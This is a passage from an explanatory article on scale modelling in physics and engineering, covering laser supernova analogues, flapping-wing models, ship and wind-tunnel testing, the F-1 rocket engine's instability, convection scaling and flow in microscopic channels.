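|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 million km | 50 micrometres | 20 trillion |
| Density (g/cm³) | 0.008 | 4 | 1/500 |
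| Pressure (million atmospheres) | about 40 | about 0.6 | 67 |
| Time since the start | 2,000 seconds | 20 nanoseconds | 100 billion |

The formula gives 20 trillion × √(1/(500 × 67)), or about 110 billion, which agrees well with the last row. The time ratio is smaller than the length ratio because matter in the target moves about 180 times more slowly than in the star.

In the first experiments, the researchers used the Nova laser at Livermore to send a shock through 85 micrometres of copper into a layer of plastic. The copper stood in for the star's denser helium and the plastic for its hydrogen. The researchers had cut ripples into the boundary, 200 micrometres from crest to crest. By 33 nanoseconds, the copper spikes and plastic bubbles had grown to span 200 micrometres from tip to tip. A simulation program written for supernovae reproduced that distance, but not the finer shapes. Later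 experiments produced sharper images and led to much the same conclusion. With one newer program, the calculated length of the spikes changed as the researchers refined the grid and did not converge towards the measured value.

Remington, Drake and Ryutov conclude that errors in simulating the large-scale mixing are unlikely to explain SN 1987A. That seems fair, and it makes the things the experiment leaves out more likely explanations. The copper and plastic were flat, so they could represent the curved boundary only until its radius had changed by about 20%. The Reynolds numbers were large in both cases but far from equal, so the finest eddies may differ. The target contains no collapsing core, no neutrinos and no nuclear burning. The experiment also doesn't speed up radioactive decay. The decay of nickel-56 helps to make a supernova shine for weeks, but its half-life is about six days,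 so almost none would decay in 20 nanoseconds.

One nanosecond in the laboratory stands for about a year in the expanding debris of a supernova. *Laboratory Modeling of Supernova Remnants Collisions* (2025) applies the same scaling to two colliding clouds of debris. Each cloud has its own set of ratios, so the researchers had to use averages that fit neither exactly. Radiation adds another difficulty. *Laboratorial radiative shocks with multiple parameters and first quantifying verifications* (2024) scales shocks in xenon gas up to the explosions of stars 40 and 50 times as massive as the Sun. The researchers measured the speed of the shocks but took the temperature from a simulation, so the comparison depends partly on calculation.

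The research has moved much more slowly than the experiments themselves. The first results appeared in 1997, and in 2005 Remington, Drake and Ryutov still described experiments on turbulence as under way. Researchers have to machine each target, get time on a very large laser and interpret blurred X-ray images, so cutting the run from 20 nanoseconds to two would not have made the research noticeably faster.

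### A fly's wing made large and slow

Sometimes the small process is too fast, and a larger model helps. A fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, and the forces on the wings are too small and brief to measure easily. The biologist Michael Dickinson told Scientific American, in *Fly Like a Fly*, that according to the theory of fixed-wing aircraft, insects can't fly. His group at Berkeley built two 25-centimetre Plexiglas wings and flapped them in a tank of mineral oil. Six motors copied the fly's movements while sensors at the base of the wing measured the forces.

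A fruit fly's wing is about 2.5 millimetres long, so the model was 100 times larger and n was 1/100. Keeping the Reynolds number the same requires the time for one beat to be proportional to L²/ν. In air, the model would have to beat 10,000 times more slowly than the fly's wing. In an oil with nine times the kinematic viscosity of air, it beats about 1,100 times more slowly, or roughly once every five seconds.

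The oil also makes the forces large enough to measure. When two flows have the same Reynolds number, the group ρF/μ² is the same in both, so the force depends on the fluid and not on the size of the wing. If a giant wing flapped in air at the speed that gives the same Reynolds number, the forces on it would be the same as those on the fly, which add up to about the weight of a milligram. In the oil they are about 60,000 times larger, comparable to the weight of an egg.

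Dickinson, Lehmann and Sane (1999), in *Wing Rotation and the Aerodynamic Basis of Insect Flight*, traced the fly's extra lift to three effects. During each sweep, the wing meets the air at an angle so steep that an aircraft's wing would stall, but the stroke ends before the lift collapses. As the wing flips over at the end of the stroke, its rotation adds lift. On the way back, the wing gets a further push from air left swirling by the previous stroke. Each beat in the experiment took a thousand times longer than a fly's, but the experiment gave an answer sooner because the instruments could follow the slower motion.

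The same rig can also stand in for wings of other sizes. *Rotational accelerations stabilize leading edge* used thick oil, thin oil and water to obtain Reynolds numbers of 110, 1,400 and 14,000 without a new tank for each.

### Drexler's frequency rule

Drexler's case for fast molecular machines, set out in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), starts from the elastic ratio. The stiffness of a part, meaning the force needed to stretch it by a given distance, is proportional to its length if its shape stays the same. Its mass is proportional to the cube of its length. The frequency of vibration goes as the square root of stiffness over mass, so it is proportional to

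√(L/L³) = 1/L.

A part a million times shorter vibrates a million times faster. This rule works well in existing devices. Many phones, for example, filter radio signals with films about a micrometre thick that vibrate billions of times a second.

Going from a vibrating film to a working machine takes more assumptions. The material must keep its stiffness and density when it is only a few atoms thick. Every part must shrink in the same proportion and bear the same stress, so that it moves at the same speed over a shorter path. Friction and any surrounding liquid must not slow the parts down. The motors must be able to drive the faster cycles, and the heat must escape. At the same speed and stress, a machine n times smaller handles n times as much power per unit volume, so a block packed with such machines could become extremely hot.

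*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the figures that Drexler considered achievable, including mechanical systems running at about a billion cycles a second and cooling that removes 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre. Rintamaki thinks the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, but found only a handful of relevant experiments and no motor built by mechanically positioning its atoms. The frequency rule is therefore well established for vibration but not for a whole molecular machine. Drexler's list already assumes that a whole device would work more slowly, since one device could assemble molecules at upwards of a million operations a second, about a thousandth of the mechanical frequency.

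Even with a machine that met all these targets, an experiment would take at least as long as the process being studied. A fast device can set up the experiment sooner and record it in finer detail, but a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes still takes 20 minutes, whether a sensor checks it once or a trillion times.

Shrinking the sample does help if part of the wait is for mixing. Suppose a chemical must diffuse through a centimetre of still water, which takes about 28 hours, and then react for an hour. In a sample 100 times thinner, diffusion takes ten seconds, and the total falls from 29 hours to just over one. Making the sample another ten times thinner saves less than ten seconds. To shorten the remaining hour, the chemist has to speed up the reaction itself with a catalyst, a higher concentration or more heat.

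## What if the model cannot match every ratio?

A ship makes waves and rubs against the water, so a model has to match two dimensionless groups. The Froude number governs the waves, and the Reynolds number governs the friction along the hull. In ordinary water, a small model can match only one.

A 1/25 model, like Port Revel's ships, matches the prototype's Froude number by moving five times more slowly. Its Reynolds number, VL/ν, is then 5 × 25 = 125 times too low. To correct that, the engineer would need a liquid with 1/125 of water's kinematic viscosity. In general, a model n times smaller needs a liquid whose kinematic viscosity is lower by a factor of n^1.5, which Heller derives by setting the Froude and Reynolds numbers equal in model and prototype.

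No such liquid exists. Mercury has about a ninth of water's kinematic viscosity, which would suit a 1/4 model. Even liquid helium at its boiling point has about a fortieth, which is still too high. The engineer could keep the water and match the Reynolds number, but the model would then have to move 25 times faster than the ship, or 250 metres a second for a ship travelling at 10 metres a second.

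### Froude's remedy for ships

The English engineer William Froude found a way around the problem in the 1870s. He divided a ship's resistance into friction and the rest, which comes mostly from making waves. He assumed that friction depends only on the Reynolds number and the rest only on the Froude number. He could then calculate the friction and use the model to measure the rest.

Suppose a ship is 200 metres long, moves at 10 metres a second and has 8,000 square metres of hull under water. Its 1/25 model is 8 metres long, moves at 2 metres a second and has 12.8 square metres under water.

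1. Tow the model and measure its total resistance. Suppose it is 90 newtons.
2. Calculate the friction on a flat plate with the model's length, speed and wetted area. Froude got his figures by towing planks. A standard modern formula gives 71 newtons.
3. Subtract the friction, which leaves 19 newtons.
4. Scale up the remainder. Force goes as density times speed squared times length squared, so the factor is 25 × 625 = 15,625, and 19 newtons become about 297,000.
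5. Calculate the friction on the full-sized hull with the same formula, which gives about 563,000 newtons, and add it. The total is 860,000 newtons.

Simply multiplying the 90 newtons by 15,625 would have given 1.4 million newtons, more than 60% too high. Friction makes up 79% of the model's resistance but only 65% of the ship's.

Froude checked his method by towing a full-sized naval ship, HMS Greyhound, at sea, and the results broadly agreed with his predictions. The method is still an approximation, because a curved hull does not have quite the same friction as a flat plate, and the waves and the friction affect each other slightly. The water next to a small hull may also flow smoothly where the water next to a ship is turbulent. Model makers often attach small rough elements to the hull to make the flow turbulent, as Heller shows in photographs of models at Southampton.

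Froude's remedy works because friction on a plate is simple enough to study separately. An engineer cannot subtract the mismatched part without an independent way to calculate it.

### Wind tunnels and the C-141

Aircraft models have a similar conflict. A 1/100 model in the same air needs 100 times the aircraft's speed to match its Reynolds number. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second, so the model would need 25,000 metres a second, more than 70 times the speed of sound. That would change the Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound), which matters at least as much as the Reynolds number at high speed.

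If the speed has to stay roughly the same, the engineer can pressurise the tunnel, because the Reynolds number is proportional to the density of the air. Even though air at cruising height is thin, a 1/100 model would need more than 30 atmospheres at room temperature to match the real aircraft's Reynolds number. The air would then push on each square centimetre of the model about 150 times harder than on the real wing, enough to bend the model out of shape or break its mount.

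Cooling the gas raises the Reynolds number without adding to this load. Cold gas is denser and less viscous, and sound travels more slowly in it, so the fan can drive the flow to a given Mach number at a lower speed. Cooling nitrogen from room temperature to −150 °C more than triples the Reynolds number at the same pressure and Mach number. About ten atmospheres would then be enough for the 1/100 model.

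The National Transonic Facility in the United States and the European Transonic Windtunnel use cold and high pressure to come close to the Reynolds numbers of flight. They are much less productive than ordinary tunnels because their operators have to evaporate large amounts of liquid nitrogen, wait for the model to reach a steady temperature, and warm everything up again before anyone can touch the model. Manufacturers therefore do much of their testing in ordinary tunnels, where the Reynolds numbers are too low, and correct the results.

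Such a correction failed for the Lockheed C-141, a US military transport of the 1960s. At cruising speed, the air over its wing accelerates past the speed of sound, then slows abruptly at a shock wave. The shock was farther back in flight than in the wind tunnel, in some cases by 20% of the distance from the wing's front edge to its rear edge. This changed the wing's lift and pushed the nose down harder than the designers had predicted. Designers use the lift and this nose-down effect to decide how strong the structure must be.

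Engineers first checked whether the real wing was twisting differently under load, but tunnel tests with several amounts of twist showed that this explained little. They then turned to the boundary layer, the thin layer of slowed air next to the surface. At a low Reynolds number this layer is thicker in proportion to the wing and more likely to separate from the surface at the shock, and this separation moves the shock forward.

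Engineers usually fixed a rough strip near the front of the model wing so that the boundary layer would become turbulent early, as it does in flight. This had probably made the error worse, because a turbulent layer thickens quickly and the model's was too thick by the time it reached the shock. When researchers moved the strip back, the layer stayed thin for longer and the shock moved close to its position in flight.

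To put the strip in the right place, an engineer has to know how thick the layer will be on the real aircraft. Experience with similar wings helps, but an unconventional aircraft has no historical data to compare with, as Yarbasi and Mavris (2024) point out in *A Methodology to Identify Physical or Computational Experiment Conditions for Uncertainty Mitigation*. They add that aircraft makers try to limit the number of full-scale tests but still need them in some cases, including certification.

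### Raising gravity

Gravity appears in the Froude number but not in the Reynolds number, so changing it can let a ship model match both. If the model is n times smaller and uses the same liquid, its speed must be n times higher to match the Reynolds number. In V²/(gL), the square of the Froude number, V² then rises by a factor of n² and L falls by a factor of n, so g must rise by a factor of n³ to keep the value the same. This is far more than the n times normal gravity that soil models need. Everything in the ship model would then happen n² times sooner, as drainage does in a soil centrifuge.

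In *Spatial and temporal scaled physical modeling of fluid convection using hypergravity*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in a centrifuge at Zhejiang University. They injected dyed fresh water into a tank of brine, and the jet curved upwards because brine is denser. They then repeated the experiment at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 scale, which required 8, 27 and 64 times normal gravity. The jet in the half-sized model looked much like the full-sized one, including in how its turbulence developed, but took a quarter of the time.

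They also ran the quarter-sized model at several levels of gravity and compared the jet's path and width with those of the full-sized jet.

| Gravity | Average error in path | Average error in width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 17.9% | 35.7% |
| 8 g | 13.9% | 24.3% |
| 10 g | 11.5% | 19.6% |
| 27 g | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| 64 g | 3.2% | 8.1% |

The results support the theory and show that raising gravity helps even when an experimenter cannot raise it by the full factor of n³. But the prototype was only a jet in a laboratory tank, and n³ grows too fast for the method to work for much larger prototypes. At 300 g, the limit of the CHIEF1300 centrifuge, n can be at most 6.7, so the 200-metre ship would need a model 30 metres long. A 1/25 model would need 15,625 g.

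Spinning also adds an error, because the Coriolis effect pushes moving liquid sideways inside the rotating tank. The push grows with the liquid's speed. In the two fastest sets of tests, Li and colleagues found that the path was less accurate at 64 g than at 27 g. A longer arm would reduce this error, because it produces the same gravity at a lower rate of rotation.

The centrifuge is often unnecessary, because a round jet's shape changes very little as its Reynolds number rises above about 2,000. A quarter-sized model at normal gravity has one-eighth the Reynolds number of the full-sized jet, so the model's exceeds 2,000 whenever the full-sized jet's exceeds 16,000.

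### Scale effects in water

Hydraulic engineers usually match the Froude number, accept that the other ratios won't match, and try to keep the resulting scale effects small. Whether they succeed depends on what they want to measure.

One of the mismatched groups is the Weber number, ρV²L/σ, which compares inertia with surface tension, σ. In a model that uses water and matches the Froude number, V² and L are both n times smaller, so the Weber number is n² times too low. Surface tension hardly affects a river or a dam, but it can dominate in a shallow tray of water. A centrifuge could match the Weber and Froude numbers together, but according to Li and colleagues that takes n² times normal gravity, so it cannot match the Reynolds number in the same test.

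Scale models of flowing water reproduce trapped air least accurately. Heller compares photographs of the spillway at Gebidem Dam in Switzerland with those of its 1/30 model, in which the Weber number was 900 times too low. The jet leaving the real spillway contains far more air than the model's. Bubbles do not shrink in proportion to the model, so they are relatively large and escape sooner. The model can still give the right discharge, the volume of water passing each second. *Two-phase air-water flows* (Pfister and Chanson, 2014) concludes that small models systematically underestimate how much air the water takes in, and that bubble sizes can be wrong even in relatively large laboratory models. Engineers need these figures because air in the water protects a spillway's concrete from damage by collapsing vapour bubbles.

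In a model that matches the Froude number, the material of a solid structure should also be n times less stiff than in the prototype. If the model maker uses the same material, the structure is n times too stiff and may survive waves that would break the real one. Heller says this error was partly responsible for the failure of the breakwater at Sines in Portugal.

A scale series can show how small a model can be before its results become unreliable. The engineer runs the same test on at least three models of different sizes and looks for the size at which the converted results begin to differ. Heller and two colleagues did this for the waves that a landslide makes when it falls into a lake. In one series, the water was 40, 20 and 10 centimetres deep. The main wave in the middle model closely matched the one in the largest, but the one in the smallest was too low. From seven such series,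 they concluded that the error in the highest wave stays below 2% if the Reynolds number is at least 300,000 and the Weber number at least 5,000, which in practice means water at least 20 centimetres deep.

Even the largest model in a scale series may have errors, so comparison with a real event is a better check. In 1958 a landslide in Lituya Bay, Alaska, sent a wave 524 metres up the opposite shore, stripping away the forest. Researchers reproduced that height satisfactorily at a scale of 1/675, in water 18 centimetres deep.

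The length ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. A model 675 times smaller than Lituya Bay gave good results, while halving the depth from 20 to 10 centimetres spoiled a laboratory wave. It is safer to set a minimum for the model itself, and Heller collected such limits for many kinds of flow.

| What the engineer wants to know | Minimum for the model |
|---|---|
| How far a jet flies off a spillway's ski jump | Approaching water 4 cm deep |
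| Shape of water falling over a sharp-edged weir | Water 4.5 cm above the edge |
| Height of a wave from a landslide | Still water 20 cm deep |
| Flood after a dam breaks suddenly | Still water 30 cm deep |
| Hole that a current digs around a pier, within 5% | Pier 40 cm across |
| Force of waves breaking on a slope | Waves 50 cm high |

These limits are safe only for prototypes similar to those they were derived from. They also restrict how much time shrinking an experiment can save. Going from 1/25 to 1/100 scale only halves the duration of a wave test, and the smaller model may be below its minimum depth.

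Viscosity and surface tension usually damp the model's motion too much, so its waves are more often too low than too high. An engineer who knows the direction of the error can add a margin. Formulas can correct the result in some cases, such as the decay of a single wave travelling along a channel.

In some flows, matching the Reynolds number matters much less. Heller (2016), in *Reynolds number invariance and self-similarity in Froude modelling*, reviewed flows whose results stop depending on the Reynolds number once it is high enough, a case of complete similarity. His examples include tidal turbines, the mixing of liquids in treatment tanks, and currents of dense fluid flowing along the bottom beneath a lighter one. In a turbulent flow, large eddies pass their energy to smaller and smaller ones until viscosity turns it into heat. A lower Reynolds number removes the smallest eddies but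 hardly changes how much energy the large ones lose. A model of such a flow can therefore have a Reynolds number far below that of the full-size flow and still give the right energy losses, though not the right fine structure.

### Sand, rivers and landscapes

Models with moving sand are harder to get right. Coastal Wiki's *Scaling Issues in Hydraulic Modelling* calls coastal models with a movable bed perhaps the most difficult of all physical hydraulic models. Half-millimetre sand shrunk 100 times would become five-micrometre particles, which stick together and drift in the water instead of rolling along the bottom. Heller reports that water moves grains differently when they are smaller than about 0.22 millimetres, and that some engineers use grains of at least half a millimetre to prevent sticking.

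Engineers compensate by using larger, lighter grains, or by making the model deeper than true scale. A typical river model is 800 times smaller than the river in length and width but only 100 times smaller in depth. The deeper water flows faster and has better Reynolds and Weber numbers, but the slopes are eight times too steep and the currents no longer swirl correctly in three dimensions. The engineer also can no longer calculate how many days on the river an hour in the model represents, and has to measure it by reproducing a past change whose real duration is known.

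*The "unreasonable effectiveness" of stratigraphic and geomorphic experiments* (Paola, Straub and colleagues, 2009) reviews experiments such as river deltas built in laboratory basins a few metres wide. It finds that they work well, although by the rules of formal similarity they should be almost useless. Small streams running over sand build channels, deltas and layers of sediment that compare well with natural ones, even though the dimensionless groups are far from equal and the experiments leave out many natural processes.

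Their explanation starts from river networks, where a small branch looks much like the whole network. This suggests that the process shaping the landscape works in much the same way over a wide range of sizes. They argue that if part of a landscape resembles the whole, a small copy should too. They urge experimenters to worry less about matching every group and to study what causes this independence of scale and where it ends.

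This is a good reason to trust such experiments on patterns, such as how often a channel suddenly changes course compared with how fast the delta grows, but a weaker reason to trust them on a particular river. Sticky mud and plant roots hold real banks together, and their strength does not scale with the size of the basin. An engineer predicting whether a specific bridge will lose its foundations in the next flood still needs the matched groups and minimum sizes.

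### The F-1 rocket engine

When several processes interact and each scales differently, a small test may be impossible to correct. This happened with the F-1, the engine Rocketdyne developed for the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. Each F-1 produced 1.5 million pounds of thrust, and the rocket needed five.

The trouble was combustion instability, in which a pressure wave in the chamber disturbs the burning fuel and the disturbed burning strengthens the wave. This can destroy the engine within a fraction of a second. The design of the injector, the metal plate that sprays fuel and liquid oxygen into the chamber, largely determines whether such waves grow or die away.

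Rocketdyne began by enlarging injectors from smaller engines. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that 20 of 44 tests between January 1959 and May 1960 became unstable spontaneously. The next designs followed the H-1, a smaller engine that burned the same propellants and had been more stable, but they failed as well. *Stages to Saturn*, NASA's history of the Saturn rockets, lists several simultaneous changes, including higher pressure, a differently proportioned chamber and a much greater diameter. It concludes that scaling up the H-1 injector was "basically impossible".

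Engineers then tried new designs in a small, flat, low-pressure chamber with transparent walls, where they could film the spray and the flames. The best designs went on to full-sized tests and seemed to have solved the problem, until instability destroyed an engine on 28 June 1962. Two more engines were lost in the following months.

The small rigs were useful, but each differed from the F-1 in a way that mattered. The transparent chamber ran at less than half the F-1's pressure. A second rig, ready by June 1963, reached about the right pressure but was only a thin slice of the chamber, so it could not contain waves that travel all the way around. In tests on the H-1 engine, larger fuel holes improved stability, and an injector without baffles (metal walls that divide its face into compartments) never recovered from a disturbance. These findings correctly indicated what kinds of changes would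 help the F-1, but they did not show which injector would be stable.

No smaller chamber could have settled the question, because the characteristic times do not all shrink with the chamber. A pressure wave takes a little under a millisecond to cross the F-1's one-metre chamber, and half as long to cross one half as wide. A fuel droplet of a given size, at the same pressure and temperature, takes the same time to evaporate and burn in both. The instability depends on how these two times match, so a stable small engine can become unstable when enlarged. Shrinking the droplets as well would require different injector holes, and how the droplets break up depends on other dimensionless groups.

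Rocketdyne and NASA therefore had to test at full size. Oefelein and Yang count about 3,200 full-scale tests during the F-1's development. About 2,000 were part of Project First, the programme set up in October 1962 to fix the instability. The programme tested 14 injection patterns and 15 baffle arrangements. NASA approved the injector for flight in January 1965 and the engine for crewed missions in September 1966.

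Engineers saved time with a better test on the full-sized engine. Instability occurs at random, so they had previously needed hundreds of firings to learn how often a design failed. Now they set off a small bomb inside the running engine and timed its recovery. In early tests, the disturbance lasted more than 1.6 seconds. The final design, with wider fuel holes and rearranged baffles, recovered in less than a tenth of a second.

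Even this success did not produce a general rule. Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket's development, complained in 1962 that a solution for one engine usually didn't work for another. In 1967, after the F-1 had qualified for flight, Rocketdyne's William Brennan said engineers still did not completely understand the causes.

### Heat in very strong convection

Scientists who study heat inside planets and stars cannot build and test the prototype, as the F-1's engineers could, so they have to measure a small flow and extrapolate.

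Their standard experiment is Rayleigh–Bénard convection: a container of fluid that is hot at the bottom and cold at the top. Two dimensionless groups describe how hard the heating drives the flow and how much heat it carries. The first is the Rayleigh number,

Ra = gαΔT L³/(νκ),

where α is how much the fluid expands when warmed, ΔT the temperature difference, L the depth and κ the rate at which heat diffuses. The second is the Nusselt number, Nu, the heat that crosses the layer divided by the heat that would cross it if the fluid stood still.

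In ordinary laboratory conditions, Nu grows roughly as Ra^(1/3). In 1962 the physicist Robert Kraichnan predicted that at very high Rayleigh numbers the exponent would rise to 1/2, with a small correction. Physicists call this the ultimate regime. It should begin when the flow in the thin layers next to the plates changes from smooth to turbulent, which lets heat through more easily.

Experimenters have reached a Rayleigh number of about 10^17 in the laboratory by using cold helium gas, which has a very low viscosity and diffuses heat very slowly. They still disagree about whether anyone has seen the ultimate regime.

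Shishkina and Lohse (2024), in *Ultimate regime of Rayleigh–Bénard turbulence*, argue that all the large experiments show this regime. They replotted the data to account for differences in the Prandtl number, ν/κ, between experiments. In every set, the exponent rose from about 1/3 to between 0.4 and 0.5 at the highest Rayleigh numbers, but the rise began at a different point in each experiment. They expect this because the layers, like water flowing in a pipe, can become turbulent earlier or later depending on how strongly they are disturbed. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since an experiment that shows no change may not have reached a high enough Rayleigh number.

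The rise could also come from the apparatus. In *Experimental Challenges in Determining Heat Transfer Efficiency Scaling*, Urban, Musilová and colleagues (2026) examined the errors in their own helium experiment in Brno, which used a cylinder 30 centimetres high and wide at about 5 degrees above absolute zero. The largest error came from measuring the temperature difference between the plates, which they knew to within about two thousandths of a degree. If the plates differ by 0.04 degrees, that is a 5% error, and it shifts Nu/Ra^(1/3) by about 7%. A true change of exponent from 1/3 to 0.4 would raise the same quantity by only 17% over a tenfold increase in Ra.

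A second problem is that the theory assumes the fluid has the same properties throughout. Helium's properties vary between the plates, especially when the gas is close to condensing, and this variation can look like a change of regime. Urban and colleagues found that their corrections did not alter the overall shape of the curve, but they warn of "difficulties in claiming any particular scaling at very high Ra".

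Simulations have not ended the dispute either. In *Classical 1/3 Nusselt number scaling in highly turbulent compressible convection*, Tiwari and Verma (2025) simulated a compressible gas, like the gas in a star. They found exponents of 0.32 in two dimensions, up to a Rayleigh number of 10^16, and 0.31 in three dimensions, up to 10^11. The two-dimensional result covers a huge range, but turbulence behaves differently in two dimensions than in three. The three-dimensional result stops well short of where most researchers expect the change.

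Two-dimensional simulations can also mislead if they stop too soon. *Thermal convection in one, two, three and four dimensions* (2026) describes earlier simulations by Pandey and Sreenivasan in which heat transport swung widely and the flow took so long to settle that claims to have seen the ultimate regime became quite uncertain.

*Transition to the ultimate regime of turbulent convection* (2025) provides evidence on the other side from a different arrangement, using three-dimensional simulations of light and heavy fluid passing each other in a sloping duct. Above a Rayleigh number of about 10^8, the exponent for mass transport rose from 1/3 to 1/2 as the layers near the walls became turbulent. This makes Kraichnan's mechanism more credible, but a sloping duct has a strong flow along its walls, so the change may happen at a far lower Rayleigh number there than in an upright container. The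 new exponent also depends on where the heat enters. *Ultimate regimes in horizontal and internally heated convection* (2026) predicts an ultimate exponent of 1/3 for fluid heated and cooled along the same horizontal surface.

The choice of exponent matters more the further a scientist extrapolates from the measurements. Suppose a scientist measures the heat transport, Nu, at a Rayleigh number of 10^12 and needs it at 10^24. With an exponent of 1/3, Nu increases 10,000 times. If the ultimate regime had already begun at 10^12, the formula of Shishkina and Lohse, in which Nu grows as Ra^(1/2)/(log Ra)², would increase it 250,000 times. If the regime began later, the increase would be somewhere between the two. The highest Rayleigh number measured in a laboratory is still ten million times lower than the target.

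## Do fluids and heat behave the same in microscopic spaces?

A cube with sides of length L has a surface area of 6L² and a volume of L³, so its surface-to-volume ratio is 6/L. If the sides become 1,000 times shorter, the ratio becomes 1,000 times larger. Weight and inertia depend on volume, while wall friction, adhesion and surface tension act where one material meets another, so these surface effects overtake weight and inertia as an experiment shrinks.

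A drop of water L across weighs about ρgL³, and surface tension, σ, holds it together with a force of about σL. In a one-centimetre drop, the weight is about 14 times the surface tension force, so the drop spreads into a puddle. In a ten-micrometre drop, the surface tension force is about 70,000 times the weight, and the drop can hang from a ceiling until it evaporates. The water in a model waterfall ten micrometres high would cling to the rock as a bead. Adhesion also tends to make the moving parts of microscopic machines stick together.

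### Smooth flow in narrow channels

Friction also suppresses turbulence. In 1883 Osborne Reynolds injected dye into water flowing through a glass pipe. *New Experiments Set the Scale for the Onset of Turbulence* (Physics Today, 2004) recounts that eddies typically appeared above a Reynolds number of about 2,000, though the exact threshold depended strongly on disturbances.

Water moving at 10 centimetres a second through a channel 100 micrometres wide has a Reynolds number of 10. To reach 2,000, it would have to move at 20 metres a second, which would take about six atmospheres of pressure per centimetre of channel. The pressure needed to reach a given Reynolds number is inversely proportional to the cube of the width, so a ten-micrometre channel would need more than 6,000 atmospheres per centimetre. Water in microchannels therefore almost always flows smoothly, and two streams side by side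 mix only by diffusion.

Gases are easier to push than liquids because they are less dense. In *Experimental validation of a two equation RANS transitional turbulence model*, Rehman and Morini (2020) drove nitrogen through channels 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres across and reached full turbulence. But slow water in a microchannel cannot stand in for a river or a large mixing tank. Some turbulent flows hardly change as the Reynolds number falls, but only until the turbulence disappears.

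### Turbulence that seemed to start too early

In the 1990s some researchers reported that turbulence began at much lower Reynolds numbers in very small channels. *A Comparative Analysis of Studies on Heat Transfer and Fluid Flow* (Sobhan and Garimella, 2001) compared the results. In one set of experiments with water, turbulence seemed to start at a Reynolds number of about 700 in the larger channels and 300 in those narrower than about 200 micrometres. If that was right, matching the Reynolds number would not be enough to make a small flow behave like a large one, even in a channel hundreds of thousands of times wider than a water molecule.

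Sobhan and Garimella found little agreement between the research groups, and no evidence that water had stopped behaving as a continuous fluid. They suspected that rough walls, disturbances at the channel entrances and measurement errors caused the disagreement. Small errors in diameter matter a great deal because the calculated friction depends on its fourth power. Measuring a 50-micrometre tube as 52.5 micrometres makes the calculated friction about a fifth too high.

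In 2004 two engineers published a much more careful test. They pushed several liquids through glass tubes between 50 and 247 micrometres wide and made more than 1,500 measurements of pressure and flow. Below a Reynolds number of 1,800, friction matched the ordinary law to within a few per cent. They also tracked tiny particles in the liquid to see when its speed began to fluctuate. Turbulence began at Reynolds numbers of 1,800 to 2,000, never at the low values reported earlier.

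Han and Kedzierski (2008), in *Micro Effects for Single Phase Pressure Drop In Microchannels*, then varied possible causes of the early results. They compared glass, plastic and steel tubes, and distilled, deionized and tap water, with and without filtering. They found no early turbulence either. According to Rehman and Morini, recent reviews also support the ordinary laws.

There is still some dissent. Chen, Wu and He (2015), in *Investigation on liquid flow characteristics in microtubes*, tested 20 tubes and found normal friction while the flow was smooth. But they reported that turbulence started at a Reynolds number of 1,957 in a tube 776 micrometres wide and at only 302 in the narrowest tube, which was 44.5 micrometres wide. Their formula gives about 330 for a 50-micrometre tube, a size that the 2004 test included.

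Chen and colleagues inferred the start of turbulence from pressure alone, as the point where friction began to rise above its smooth-flow value. Pressure lost at the ends of a tube can also look like extra friction, and Chen's team allowed for less of this loss than some other researchers had. The 2004 measurements of the moving liquid are better evidence, so the reports of early turbulence in rigid tubes were probably wrong, although the low values from 2015 still need an explanation.

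Turbulence can start at a lower Reynolds number than usual if the channel walls are soft. *Transition to turbulence in a soft-walled microchannel* (Kumaran, 2014) reports it at a Reynolds number as low as 200 in channels 100 micrometres high. The flow deforms a soft wall, and the moving wall disturbs the flow. An engineer can account for this by adding a dimensionless group that compares the wall's stiffness with the forces in the liquid.

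### Gases and the Knudsen number

Gases depart from the ordinary flow equations at much larger sizes than liquids do. A gas molecule flies some distance, on average, before it hits another one. This distance is the mean free path, λ, and in room air it is about 68 nanometres. The Knudsen number compares it with the size of the channel, L:

Kn = λ/L.

| Knudsen number | Regime | Channel size for room air | Behaviour |
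|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Continuum | Above 7 micrometres | Ordinary equations, with the gas at rest against the wall |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | Slip | 0.7 to 7 micrometres | Ordinary equations, but the gas slides along the wall |
| 0.1 to 10 | Transitional | 7 nanometres to 0.7 micrometres | Ordinary equations fail, and collisions have to be treated statistically |
| Above 10 | Free molecular | Below 7 nanometres | Molecules hit the walls much more often than each other |

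The boundaries are conventions, and the change from one regime to the next is gradual.

In a flat channel one micrometre high, room air has a Knudsen number (Kn) of 0.068, which is in the slip regime. The air moves roughly as if each wall were one mean free path farther back. This multiplies the flow by 1 + 6Kn, or about 1.4, so a calculation that ignores slip underestimates the flow by almost a third.

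A larger model can reproduce this exactly. If the engineer builds the channel 1,000 times larger and pumps the air down to a thousandth of an atmosphere, the mean free path also becomes 1,000 times longer and the Knudsen number stays the same. The viscosity of air hardly depends on its pressure, so at the same speed the Reynolds and Mach numbers match too. The air in the small channel has its normal properties, and the ordinary prediction fails only because it leaves out one dimensionless group, the Knudsen number.

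In the narrowest channels, the engineer also has to know how molecules bounce off the wall. The usual formula for the free molecular regime assumes that they leave in random directions. *Fast Mass Transport Through Sub-2-Nanometer Carbon Nanotubes* (Holt, Park and colleagues, 2006) reported more than ten times the predicted flow of gas through carbon nanotubes, hollow cylinders of carbon atoms. The molecules probably glance off the very smooth carbon and keep moving forward.

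### How small a channel can be for liquids

Liquid molecules are always in contact, so the mean free path is little use for predicting when the flow equations fail. Bocquet and Charlaix (2009), in *Nanofluidics, from bulk to interfaces*, offer a rough estimate based on time instead. Viscosity is an average over a huge number of molecular jostles, and in water the effect of each one fades in about a picosecond, τ. The average makes sense only if the flow changes more slowly than that. Motion spreads across a channel of width w in a time of about w²/ν, where ν is the kinematic viscosity, so the width has to be greater than

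√(ντ) = √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹²) = 10⁻⁹ metres,

or one nanometre, which is about three layers of water molecules.

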